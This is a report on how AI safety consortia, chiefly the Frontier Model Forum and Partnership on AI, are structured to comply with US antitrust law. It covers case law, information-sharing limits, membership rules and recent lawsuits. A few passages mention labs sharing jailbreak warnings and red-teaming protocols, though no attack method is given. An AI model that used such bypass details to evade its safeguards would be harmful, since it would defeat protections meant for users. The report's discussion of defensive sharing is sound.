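# How AI Safety Consortia Are Designed to Comply with Antitrust Law

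## What antitrust law forbids rivals to agree, and where AI rivals meet

An AI safety consortium is a standing body through which competing AI companies, sometimes joined by outsiders, work together on the safety and security of their systems. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Members of these bodies write test methods, warn each other of attacks and publish advice on how to build and release AI models. Because the companies compete for the same customers, US antitrust law limits what they may agree to and, less strictly, what they may tell one another. The consortia have responded with rules on who may join, what members may discuss, what information they may share and how to word their results.

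The main statute is the Sherman Act of 1890, whose Section 1 forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Almost every contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court has long read Section 1 to forbid only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff therefore has to prove that separate firms made an agreement and that the agreement was unreasonable.

### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 does not apply to a firm acting alone. A lab may decide by itself to hold a model back for six months, even if every customer objects, but agreeing with a rival to the same delay creates a legal problem.

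Courts can find an agreement without a signature or an explicit promise. They look for a shared commitment to a common plan, which they will infer from circumstances. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which listed all eight as recipients and demanded minimum ticket prices for later runs of their films. The distributors largely complied. Although nobody proved that they had spoken to each other about it, the Supreme Court found an agreement because each distributor knew that the plan depended on the others and went along with it.

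Parallel conduct alone does not prove an agreement, though, because firms in a concentrated market watch one another and often reach the same decision separately. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a plaintiff must allege facts that point to a prior agreement and not just to parallel choices. Otherwise the judge dismisses the case, usually before the plaintiff has seen any internal documents. Useful facts include conduct that would hurt a firm unless its rivals did the same, and private contacts shortly before a change of course. A consortium that meets every month provides such contacts. Membership alone is not proof of an agreement, but if three members postpone a launch in the week after a meeting, the case will depend on what they said there. If the consortium itself adopts a rule that binds its members, that rule is the agreement, and a court does not need to infer one.

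### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Courts judge agreements in two main ways. Under the first, the per se rule, agreements between rivals to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers or territories are illegal without proof of harm, and it is no defence that the fixed price was fair. Judges reserve this rule for conduct that experience has shown to be almost always harmful.

Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, under which courts weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The classic case is *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918). The Board, a grain exchange, barred its members from trading certain grain after hours at any price other than the day's closing bid. Although this resembled price fixing, the Supreme Court upheld the restriction, reasoning that it governed only a small part of the trade and helped the market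 work.

Courts now apply the test in steps. The plaintiff first shows a substantial harm to competition, often by proving that the defendants hold enough of the market to raise prices or reduce quality. The defendants then offer a competitive justification, such as a better product or lower costs. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit by less restrictive means. Some agreements look so plainly harmful that courts shorten the first step and go almost directly to the justification.

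Defending a case under the rule of reason takes years and requires a firm to open its files to the other side, even if it wins. Lawyers who advise a consortium therefore try to keep it out of court, which is why many consortium rules are stricter than the law requires.

### When exchanging information is the violation

If rivals exchange information, a court may treat the exchange as evidence that they agreed on something else, such as price. The exchange may also be unlawful in itself under the rule of reason, even if they never agreed on a price.

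In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), the Supreme Court condemned an exchange of price information among makers of cardboard boxes in the south-eastern United States. On request, each firm would tell a rival the latest price it had charged or quoted to a particular customer, and it expected the same in return. Although each firm remained free to set its own prices, the Court condemned the practice because a small group of firms sold most of the boxes, the product was the same whoever made it, and the exchange tended to keep prices level. By contrast, in *Maple Flooring Manufacturers Association v. United States* (1925), the Court had allowed a trade association to circulate average costs and summaries of past sales, which it also made public.

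A fairly stable set of questions has emerged from these and later cases: how few firms are in the market, whether the information is old, current or about the future, whether it identifies a particular firm or customer, and whether buyers can see it too. Frontier AI companies are at a disadvantage on the first question because only a handful of companies build frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the current limit of capability. A consortium of these companies therefore has to rely on the nature of the information it shares. It needs to keep out competitively sensitive information, meaning non-public facts such as prices, costs, release dates or product plans that would help rivals align their conduct.

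Sending the information through a third party does not remove the antitrust risk. The Justice Department and several states have sued RealPage, a company that sells rent-setting software to landlords, over its use of competing landlords' private data. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in the case, and a federal court allowed a bipartisan group of state attorneys general to continue their suit. In the same quarter, Daniel Glad, a department official, urged companies to know what data their pricing tools use and where the outputs go. A consortium's staff or shared database is in a similar position to RealPage, so the risk depends on which information passes through it.

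### Who can sue

The Justice Department enforces the Sherman Act and generally reserves criminal charges for per se offences. A company faces fines of up to $100 million, and an individual up to $1 million and ten years in prison. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brings civil cases under a separate statute that bans unfair methods of competition, and uses it against some conduct that Section 1 does not cover. In 2006, for instance, it acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper inserts, whose chief executive had described on an earnings call the terms on which the company would end a price war with its only rival. The FTC did not need to show that the rival had accepted. State attorneys general can also sue, under federal law on behalf of their residents and under their own states' statutes.

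Private plaintiffs are the hardest to predict. Anyone whom a violation has injured in their business or property can sue, and a winner recovers three times the proven loss (treble damages) plus legal fees. Liability is joint and several, so the plaintiff can collect the whole sum from any one defendant. The Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that a defendant who pays cannot make the others contribute.

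Suppose a court found that an agreement among four labs had cost their subscribers $500 million. The trebled award would be $1.5 billion. If three labs had settled early for $100 million each, the court would subtract those payments after trebling, and the fourth lab would owe $1.2 billion for a loss of which it may have caused a quarter. The arithmetic rewards whoever settles first and frightens whoever is left. It also means that a friendly attitude at the federal agencies offers limited comfort, because their decision not to sue binds neither subscribers nor the states. (A notice under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act can reduce a joint venture's exposure to actual damages.)

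### Why safety is a weak defence

The leading case suggests that a court would not go easier on rivals who had cooperated to prevent a disaster. In that case, the government sued the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics barred members from competitive bidding. A client could discuss the fee only after choosing an engineer. The society answered that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap and hasty work, making bridges and buildings dangerous.

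The Supreme Court rejected this argument without asking whether it was true. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), it called the argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule of reason, courts ask whether a restraint helps or harms competition. A defendant who argues that competition is itself the danger is addressing a different question, which Congress settled when it passed the Act. The Court added that engineers' frequent work on projects affecting public safety did not justify an exception. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* explains that the First Amendment's protections of speech and association did not prevent the government from limiting such agreements either.

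The Court still accepted that ethical norms may sometimes regulate and promote competition, and such norms can pass the rule of reason. A consortium can therefore argue that its test method promotes competition by letting customers compare the safety of rival models. If it argues instead that its agreement spares everyone a dangerous race, it is defending the removal of competition, as the engineers did.

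Lower courts have not always been so strict. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), a federal appeals court told the trial judge to look more carefully at the social benefits that elite universities claimed for their joint policy on financial aid. A consortium's lawyers could cite that case and argue that the engineers' rule concerned price, while AI safety concerns harm to people who may never buy the product. But in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case on limits to what colleges may give student athletes, the Supreme Court again declined to relax the Act for defendants who said they served important social aims, relying on the engineers' case. It is therefore safer to assume that a court will not accept saving lives as a justification for reducing competition.

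In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of antitrust specialists considered how the law should treat an agreement among AI firms to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities. One panellist objected to any approach that would let other benefits offset competitive harm, saying that the engineers' case arguably ruled it out and that the agencies lacked the expertise to judge such benefits. Another thought that ordinary rule-of-reason analysis could handle legitimate cooperation, but warned of a long history of "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

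Enforcers' recent treatment of environmental cooperation is a guide to how they view good motives. *Proceed With Caution* (Mayer Brown, Legal 500, 2026) reports that US agencies have scrutinised joint sustainability projects since the start of President Trump's second term, with enforcement mainly in oil and gas, transport and consumer goods. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has argued that collaboration among competitors that raises prices, narrows choice or cuts output threatens the harm antitrust law exists to prevent. The European Union is more permissive and treats many sustainability agreements as outside its cartel ban.

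### Three examples, from low risk to high

Suppose one lab finds a new jailbreak, a way of prompting a model so that it ignores its safety limits, and tells its rivals. The antitrust risk is low because the information is technical, has no bearing on price or launch plans, and leaves each recipient to decide for itself how to respond. Sharing it may also improve every product on the market. The risk would be higher if the warning included competitively sensitive information, such as the March release date of an affected model, or if the labs jointly decided to withdraw the affected feature.

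Publishing a common test method carries somewhat more risk, but the risk is manageable. Courts usually judge technical standards under the rule of reason and recognise that standards help buyers but that firms can abuse them. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down a rival plastic product, and the Supreme Court let a verdict against the leading steel producer stand. The Court said that private standards deserve favourable treatment when they rest on objective expert judgment and when the procedure keeps interested members from biasing the result. A test for AI models would raise the same concern if its designers had tuned it to favour their own systems. It would raise a more serious one if the members also promised each other not to release any model that failed.

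An agreement to delay releases by 90 days is legally risky because release dates, and the quality of products at release, are among the main things AI labs compete on. A plaintiff would call the agreement a bare limit on output and ask for the per se rule. The labs would reply that the rule of reason should apply because the delay was a necessary part of a wider safety project. Even if they won that argument, the engineers' case would count against them at the next step, because the benefit they claim comes from competing less. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled by accepting a court order against such agreements. Their motive was much worse than a safety consortium's would be, but the case shows that the government treats a joint slowdown of innovation as an antitrust matter even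 when no one has fixed a price.

Subscribers have already sued over something close to the third example. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed nationwide class action in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). They argue that an agreement among the main rivals to progress more slowly than they would under competition makes paid subscriptions less valuable and so harms consumers.

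Huamani's report shows that it took little to provoke the suit, but proving the agreement may be the hardest part of winning it. Endorsing an essay in public falls short of committing to a delay of any particular length, and Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which sounds like a request to start talking. Altman's reply is more useful to the plaintiffs, because he said OpenAI did not believe that it had to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation before beginning work. The plaintiffs would also have to show a loss of their own, such as a service that improved more slowly than it otherwise would have. They do not object to the companies' lobbying for regulation or for an exemption, which the law generally protects.

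### The missing guidelines

In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC issued their Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors, which companies could consult for the next 24 years. The guidelines explained step by step how the agencies judged such cooperation and set out two "safety zones" in which they would not normally bring a case. One covered most collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the affected market. The other covered joint research where at least three other independent research efforts remained in the field. Neither zone protected agreements that were illegal per se.

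The agencies withdrew the guidelines on December 11, 2024, with the FTC's commissioners splitting 3–2 along party lines. They said that the document did not address technologies such as AI and algorithmic pricing and risked "creating safe harbors that have no basis in antitrust statutes", according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024). They advised businesses to consult the statutes and the case law instead. In 2023 the agencies had already withdrawn their safe harbours for information sharing, on which, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff points out, many companies and trade associations had relied.

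Morgan Lewis' *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) reports the agencies' caution that the withdrawal did not change how they would examine collaborations. A consortium of the leading frontier labs would have struggled to meet the 20% limit anyway, though it might have qualified under the research zone, depending on whether Chinese labs counted as independent competitors. The larger loss for AI consortia is probably the guidelines' explanation, which a company lawyer could show to a nervous executive.

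The agencies' new leaders have promised to fix this. On February 23, 2026, they opened a public inquiry into replacement guidance, and the Justice Department conceded in its announcement that the withdrawal had "left the industry without guidance in this important area". Ferguson blamed the previous administration's "spite and resentment". The agencies asked which topics and technologies new guidance should cover, and gave joint licensing, algorithmic pricing, data sharing and labour collaborations as examples. They did not list AI safety, although a consortium could have raised it under data sharing. The FTC (2026) later extended the comment deadline from April 24 to May 21.

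The agencies do not appear to have issued replacement guidelines. They were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and in mid-November several members of the Chamber's AI panel were still asking for guidance. One senior US enforcer has said that the agencies need to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Ferguson, by contrast, has questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows frontier companies more collective safety work than the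 public debate suggests.

### Where AI rivals meet

Five consortia do much of the joint work that antitrust law affects. They differ most in whom they admit. Some are multistakeholder bodies, which include non-profits and academics as well as companies. Others run their projects in public and accept contributions from outsiders.

| Consortium | Founded | Members | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
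| Partnership on AI | 2016 | Companies, non-profits, universities and media organisations | Guidance on responsible practice |
| MLCommons | 2020 | Companies, academics and individual researchers | Benchmarks of AI speed and safety |
| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Companies that develop frontier models | Technical reports, and threat information shared among members |
| AI Alliance | 2023 | Companies, universities and research institutes | Open-source models, tools and data sets |
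| Coalition for Secure AI | 2024 | Technology and security companies, with open technical work | Security frameworks and open-source tools |

Google and Microsoft helped found all of these except the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched. The same few companies therefore meet in several groups, each with different rules. The Frontier Model Forum is the only one whose members are all developers of frontier models.

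## The Frontier Model Forum: legal form and closed membership

The Frontier Model Forum works mainly on the risk that AI will help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. Employees of its member companies sit on its board. Even if this work is worthwhile, an antitrust lawyer would see a small group of leading rivals that controls its own association and decides which other rivals may join.

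### A trade association run by its members

The Frontier Model Forum has 501(c)(6) tax status, which covers chambers of commerce, trade associations and other non-profits that promote the shared interests of a line of business. These organisations generally pay no income tax on their members' fees and may not distribute profits to members. Unlike charities, they may exist to serve an industry, although the Forum describes its mission as advancing the safety and security of frontier AI. Its tax status does not protect it from antitrust law.

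Separate incorporation does not protect the members either, even though the Forum is a Delaware corporation and a single corporation cannot normally conspire with itself. The National Football League's teams relied on that rule in *American Needle v. NFL* (2010), after a company they had set up to license their logos gave Reebok the exclusive right to make headwear bearing them. The Supreme Court held that the licensing decisions were still joint conduct under Section 1, because the teams remained separate businesses with competing interests in their own trademarks. By the same reasoning, if the Forum's board resolved that no member would release a certain kind of model, a court could treat the resolution as an agreement among the member companies. The board's decisions about staff or office space would not raise this problem.

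Executive director Chris Meserole runs the Forum, and the board oversees it. Each voting member of the Forum appoints one director to the board, according to the Forum's tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, which Siviq reproduces. The board had five voting directors in that first year, apparently Meserole and the four founders' appointees.

Five of the six company directors listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* worked in policy, global affairs or responsible AI, and the sixth was a director at Amazon Web Services. None had a job title in sales or pricing. This lowers the antitrust risk somewhat, because people who do not set prices have less to reveal about them and less power to change them. It helps less with release dates, which a policy team may learn early to brief governments.

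Members' fees pay for the Forum. It took in $2 million in its first financial year and $3 million in its second. Four companies belonged for most of the first year and six for the second, so both totals would fit an equal annual fee of $500,000. The Forum spent about $1.03 million in the first year, nearly a fifth of it ($202,278) on lawyers. That was a large legal bill for a body with only a handful of staff, though a new organisation needs legal advice on many matters besides antitrust.

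### What the no-lobbying policy gives up

Trade associations commonly lobby, and a 501(c)(6) organisation may do so freely, but the Forum has a policy against lobbying. On its first tax return, it ticked a box for organisations that had only in-house lobbying costs of $2,000 or less, which is consistent with having spent nothing.

Antitrust law did not require this restraint. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, rivals who jointly petition the government are largely immune from antitrust suits. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had hired a publicity firm to turn the public and lawmakers against long-distance trucking, partly through groups that only looked independent. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid rivals from seeking a law together, even to hurt a competitor. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended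 this immunity to lobbying of officials. In that case, large coal companies and a miners' union had urged the Secretary of Labor to set a higher minimum wage for firms selling coal to a federal power producer, which would have made it harder for small mines to compete.

The immunity does not cover a sham, such as a series of baseless lawsuits that a company files only to burden a rival. It also protects only the request to government, not other steps the petitioners take to apply pressure. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington, D.C., refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They were free to lobby for higher fees, but the Supreme Court held that their boycott was illegal per se. Six AI labs could therefore ask Congress together for a compulsory 90-day wait before each release, but they could not safely agree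 to observe the wait in the meantime.

Noerr-Pennington immunity often does not cover work on private standards either. The steel producer in *Allied Tube* argued that it had been petitioning government, because many states and cities copied the fire-safety association's code into law, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument. The Forum contributes to technical standards that governments may later adopt, but it could not count on the immunity if a rival accused its members of rigging a standard.

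The Forum does not lobby, so it gives up the form of joint action that antitrust law protects best. Its members can still lobby separately or through other associations, but the Forum cannot campaign on their behalf for an antitrust exemption. When Amodei asked in September 2026 for a waiver for safety conversations, he spoke for himself and his company.

The policy has more to do with credibility. Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a House subcommittee that governments and the public need trusted channels for information about frontier AI, so he would not advocate specific measures. He was answering a suspicion, dating from the Forum's first day, that it was a lobbying group. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, described it as possibly the first true AI lobby. Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer whom Confino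 interviewed, said that any attempt by an organisation to influence policy can count as lobbying.

The Forum does lobby under Fagan's definition. In the same testimony, Meserole asked for clear guidance on which security information companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. He said guidance would be especially valuable on adversarial distillation, the large-scale, unauthorised use of one company's model outputs to train another model. Federal lobbying-disclosure law uses a narrower definition and exempts testimony to congressional committees. The Forum can therefore tell Congress that the law is unclear without calling itself a lobbyist, but it does not back a bill to change the law.

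Not lobbying also has a modest antitrust benefit. To prepare a joint position on a licensing bill, for example, members might want to compare what compliance would cost them or how long it would delay their next models. The antitrust immunity for petitioning the government would protect their letter to Congress, but a plaintiff could still challenge that exchange of information if it went further than the petition needed. A body that does not lobby has less reason to collect such figures.

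### What a company must show to join

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page first requires an applicant to provide evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or to deploy them at scale. A company that mainly delivers models to customers can therefore meet this requirement. When Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, the Forum explained that members had to show they were deploying frontier models or "actively building toward" them, so a company may not need a finished model to join.

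Next, the applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and must publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks. Anyone can check whether a company has published guidelines, but the acknowledgment is a more awkward requirement because it depends partly on opinion. A capable developer that considered the societal risks exaggerated would have to change its public position or stay out of the Forum. The Forum could reply that companies cannot usefully work together on a danger that one of them denies.

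The applicant must also have a process for reviewing the safety of its models throughout their life, and that process must be able to delay or suspend deployment. This criterion comes closest to an agreement on output, so it matters that the wording leaves each company to run its own review, choose its own threshold and decide whether to hold a model back. If the Forum set a common threshold and expelled members that released a model above it, the criterion would become an agreement among members about releases.

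Members must also support safety research, including outside evaluations of models and independent studies of AI's effects on society. Some of this support is collective, through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool for outside researchers backed by the four founders and several philanthropic donors. The Forum has managed the fund directly since the previous manager announced its own closure in June 2025. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant funded a 322-question test of how well a model can help with practical problems in virology.

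Joint funding of this kind carries little antitrust risk because it adds to the research that each company does alone. The risk would be greater if the members agreed to leave a problem to the fund and stop working on it themselves, because an agreement to do less research would resemble what the government accused the carmakers of in 1969.

Finally, a member must take part in the Forum's workshops and other activities and commit to at least three years of funding. If the fee is $500,000 a year, three years would cost $1.5 million, which a company able to train a frontier model can easily afford. The commitment mostly deters companies that want to join for a few months, learn what they can and leave.

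### Applying the 12-month test to an open-weight lab

The first criterion depends on what counts as a frontier model. At the Forum's founding, the joint announcement published as Google's *Frontier Model Forum* defined one as a model that exceeded the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, this meant that a company trailing the leader by a few weeks did not have a frontier model.

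The Forum now defines a frontier model more broadly, as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months" on either a range of ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. It says it broadened the definition to bring in more companies that could contribute to its work.

Suppose that an invented lab called Tern releases an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, in June 2027. To keep the example simple, suppose also that a single score sums up the relevant benchmarks:

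| Model | In wide use since | Score | In the comparison in June 2027? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older closed model | May 2026 | 70 | Yes |
| Recent closed model | January 2027 | 80 | No |
| Newest closed model | April 2027 | 85 | No |
| Tern's open-weight model | June 2027 | 76 | It is the model under test |

Tern's model qualifies because it has to beat only the older model's score of 70. It would have failed under the 2023 definition because it is well behind the leader. In January 2028, the model that scored 80 will have been in wide use for a year and will enter the comparison, so Tern's model will stop qualifying. Tern would then need a better model, though the Forum might overlook a short gap because the criterion concerns a company's ability to build such models. It is unclear from the Forum's public criteria whether a member that falls behind permanently has to leave.

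On real benchmarks, Tern might score higher than the older model at coding but lower at biology, and the definition gives no rule for combining the results. This leaves the Forum some discretion, which it would need to apply consistently to every applicant.

The safety criteria raise a different difficulty for Tern, which cannot withdraw a model's weights once people have downloaded them and so could not fully suspend deployment after release. But the Forum asks for a process that may lead to delay or suspension, and Tern can still delay a release, so a serious review before publication should be enough. Meta's admission to the Forum supports this reading. At the Forum's launch, ITPro's *Big Tech AI alliance has ‘almost zero’ chance of achieving goals* associated Meta with "open" AI through models such as Llama 2, and the Forum accepted Meta ten months later.

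### Why a small group is both useful and risky

A warning about a way to bypass a model's safeguards is most useful when it contains enough detail to reproduce the attack, but that detail would also help an attacker, so the sender wants few recipients. If each company receiving the warning independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five recipients and about 45% with 59. The recipients also need something to offer in return, and companies with similar models are likely to find similar weaknesses. All six members have signed the Forum's 2025 agreement on sharing such information.

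Those advantages depend on direct exchange among a few leading firms, which is what worried the Supreme Court in *Container Corporation*. But *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from testing jointly, sharing information and pooling resources, even when the benefit can be demonstrated.

Membership rules cannot remove both the risk of a collusion claim and the risk of an exclusion claim. If the Forum admitted every frontier developer, nobody could complain of exclusion, but a plaintiff could argue that no competitor remained outside to undercut an agreement. Keeping some developers out preserves that outside competition but invites the complaint that the leaders are denying smaller rivals something they need.

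### When shutting out a rival is illegal

An association may turn applicants away, and most have to. The antitrust problem arises when competitors use their control of an association to weaken another competitor. *Associated Press v. United States* (1945) concerned a news cooperative whose members could share its reports only with one another, and whose bylaws made joining much harder for a newspaper that competed with an existing member. The Supreme Court upheld an order against these rules. The order still let the Associated Press restrict admission, but it could not consider whether an applicant would compete with an existing member.

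In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Exchange ordered its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to Harold Silver, a Texas securities dealer who was not a member, and his business suffered. The Supreme Court considered that a joint refusal like this would ordinarily be illegal per se. Federal securities law required the Exchange to police its members, and that duty might have excused the order if the Exchange had acted fairly. The Court held the Exchange liable because it had given Silver no notice or hearing and had refused to explain its decision.

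For some years lower courts could read *Silver* to mean that any association had to follow fair procedures before expelling a competitor. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). About a hundred office-supply retailers in the north-western United States bought goods through a cooperative, which expelled one of them without a hearing. The retailer could still buy from the cooperative's warehouse, but it lost its share of the profits, which members received as a rebate. The retailer believed that the other members had punished it for also selling wholesale. The cooperative said it had expelled the retailer for failing to report a change of ownership.

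The Court held that the missing hearing did not by itself make the expulsion illegal. Procedure had mattered in *Silver* because of the securities statute. The per se rule would apply only if the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something a firm needed to compete. Otherwise a court should use the rule of reason, since a buying cooperative lowers its members' costs and needs reasonable rules to function.

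An AI lab that the Forum rejected would probably argue that the six members have market power because they sell most frontier AI services. The Forum could answer that it sells no AI services itself, and that the relevant question is whether a lab can compete without belonging. It could cite SpaceXAI, which is not a member. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) describes how Elon Musk folded xAI into SpaceX and returned to the AI race. Outsiders can also use what the Forum publishes. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) cites the Forum's best practices, such as its protocols for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

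The rejected lab's better argument is about the security information members share privately. If members regularly learned of serious attacks weeks before everyone else, their products would be safer for a reason unrelated to their own engineering. The lab would still need to prove that the delay harmed competition, not just its own business. Until someone shows how valuable the private warnings are, the Forum seems to have the stronger case.

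Objective membership criteria further strengthen the Forum's position. They connect a refusal to the Forum's purpose, so a judge does not have to guess whether members just wanted to keep out a competitor. A company rejected for lacking published risk guidelines knows why and can publish them. The requirement of a proven commitment to safety is easier to apply inconsistently, and a rejected company that sued would look for members admitted with weaker safety records than its own. Written criteria would be little help if internal emails showed that a member had blocked an applicant to protect its own sales.

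Exclusion would do much more damage if membership became a condition of doing business. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working on a separate body that could have that effect. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* that OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, 2026. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors.

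The companies are modeling the new body on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms. FINRA operates under a federal statute and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, whereas the labs plan to proceed without government oversight after a draft executive order failed to win enough support. They would therefore lack the kind of statutory duty that might have excused the Exchange in *Silver*. If customers began to require the new body's approval, a lab that could not get it would have a much stronger antitrust claim than a lab denied membership in the Forum.

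### Current members and unpublished rules

Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that the Frontier Model Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum has announced no new member since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the list appears unchanged as of early December 2026. SpaceXAI is not a member, and neither is any Chinese developer or smaller start-up. Some of these companies may never have applied, so their absence does not show that the Forum has refused anyone.

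The Forum does not appear to have published its bylaws or an antitrust policy. It very probably has bylaws, as almost every corporation does, but Delaware does not require them to be filed. In 2023 the founders promised a charter and an advisory board, but the Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the executive director and the operating board.

Organisations must explain on the tax form how the public can see their governing documents. The Forum answered that it had spent the year developing them and had added information about membership and governance to its website. It also reported that it kept minutes of board and committee meetings and had a conflict-of-interest policy, but had no document retention policy at that time.

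The Forum may well have an unpublished antitrust policy that guides the people in its meetings, but outsiders cannot judge it. A company considering applying also cannot learn from the public criteria who would vote on its application or how to challenge a refusal. After *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, the lack of an appeal would not make a refusal illegal, but a rejected rival would cite it as a sign that the members had something to hide.

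## Partnership on AI: outsiders in the room as a check on collusion

Partnership on AI admits civil rights groups, universities, news organisations and foundations as well as companies. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists every member of the Frontier Model Forum except Anthropic as a partner, but other partners heavily outnumber them.

### A charity with an evenly split board

The Partnership is a 501(c)(3) charity, so it must serve the public rather than an industry, and gifts to it are tax-deductible. Like the Forum's tax status, this status does not protect it from antitrust law.

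Partnership on AI took in $9.02 million in 2024 and had 28 employees, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026). Its income was about three times what the Forum received in its second year. Companies supplied 53% of its reported 2025 revenue and philanthropic donors 47%. Each member company contributes annually. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* explains that the main corporate gifts go to general operating costs so that a donor cannot use them to steer a particular project.

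The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and from non-profit organisations. The first board had six of each, with Google and DeepMind sharing a seat. A later change let the board grow to 18 and opened the company seats to firms other than the founders, according to Partnership on AI's *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*. OpenAI, Intel and Capital One have since held seats.

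Partnership on AI's *Our Team* lists nine directors from companies and nine from other organizations, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the BBC and the Ford Foundation. Three of the 18 have since left, but the even split appears to have held. New directors from Google DeepMind and IBM replaced colleagues from the same companies, and when a director from a university law school stepped down, Partnership on AI appointed Christina Colclough, a workers' rights advocate.

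Under ordinary majority voting, nine company directors could block a resolution by voting together, but they would need at least one other director's vote to pass one. By contrast, company appointees fill almost all the seats on the Forum's board. The Partnership's board must approve every new partner, so in theory the companies could keep a rival out. However, an excluded rival would struggle to show much harm, because the Partnership publishes its guidance and has admitted many organisations. It had 128 partners in 16 countries in 2024, according to Partnership on AI's *Principles to Practice*, and added 13 in 2025. Partnership on AI's *Our Partners* now gives the total as 142.

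The directors approve the overall research strategy but do not decide the substance or outcome of individual projects. This rule stops a company from using its board seat to soften a report. It also means the evenly split board is absent from project group meetings, so the mix of people there depends on whom the staff invite.

The Partnership does not appear to have published an antitrust policy. Its conflict-of-interest policy requires directors and senior staff to disclose a financial interest in a transaction the board is considering. This protects the charity from self-dealing but does not govern what two rival labs tell each other at a workshop. The Partnership offers its governing documents on reasonable request, so an outsider can learn more about its rules than about the Forum's. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* lists a general counsel in 2020 and 2021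 and none since. However, these lists cover only officers and the best-paid employees, and the Partnership may use outside lawyers.

### Why outsiders might make collusion harder

The Partnership explains its mixed membership as a way to hear from people whom AI affects. It does not present the mix as an antitrust safeguard, but a lawyer defending one of its members probably would. The lawyer could make four claims:

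- Outsiders see and hear what the companies discuss.
- They have nothing to gain from higher prices or slower products.
- Their presence moves the agenda away from commercial matters.
- They can object to an improper proposal, or resign over it.

Even if all four are true, they only make an unlawful agreement less likely, and the approval of 50 charities is no defence if one is made. A charity that helped to arrange the agreement could itself become a defendant. State attorneys general recently told the federal agencies that courts should examine the structure of the market, the nature of the information exchanged and the actual effects on competition, according to the law firm Wiley's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*. None of these factors depends on whether outsiders attended the meetings.

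#### Outsiders as witnesses

Price fixing requires secrecy, so few rivals would discuss it in front of the ACLU and the Associated Press, both partners in the organization. Outsiders can also help innocent companies defend themselves. If three labs postponed launches the week after a workshop and subscribers sued, a professor who attended could testify that nobody there mentioned launch dates.

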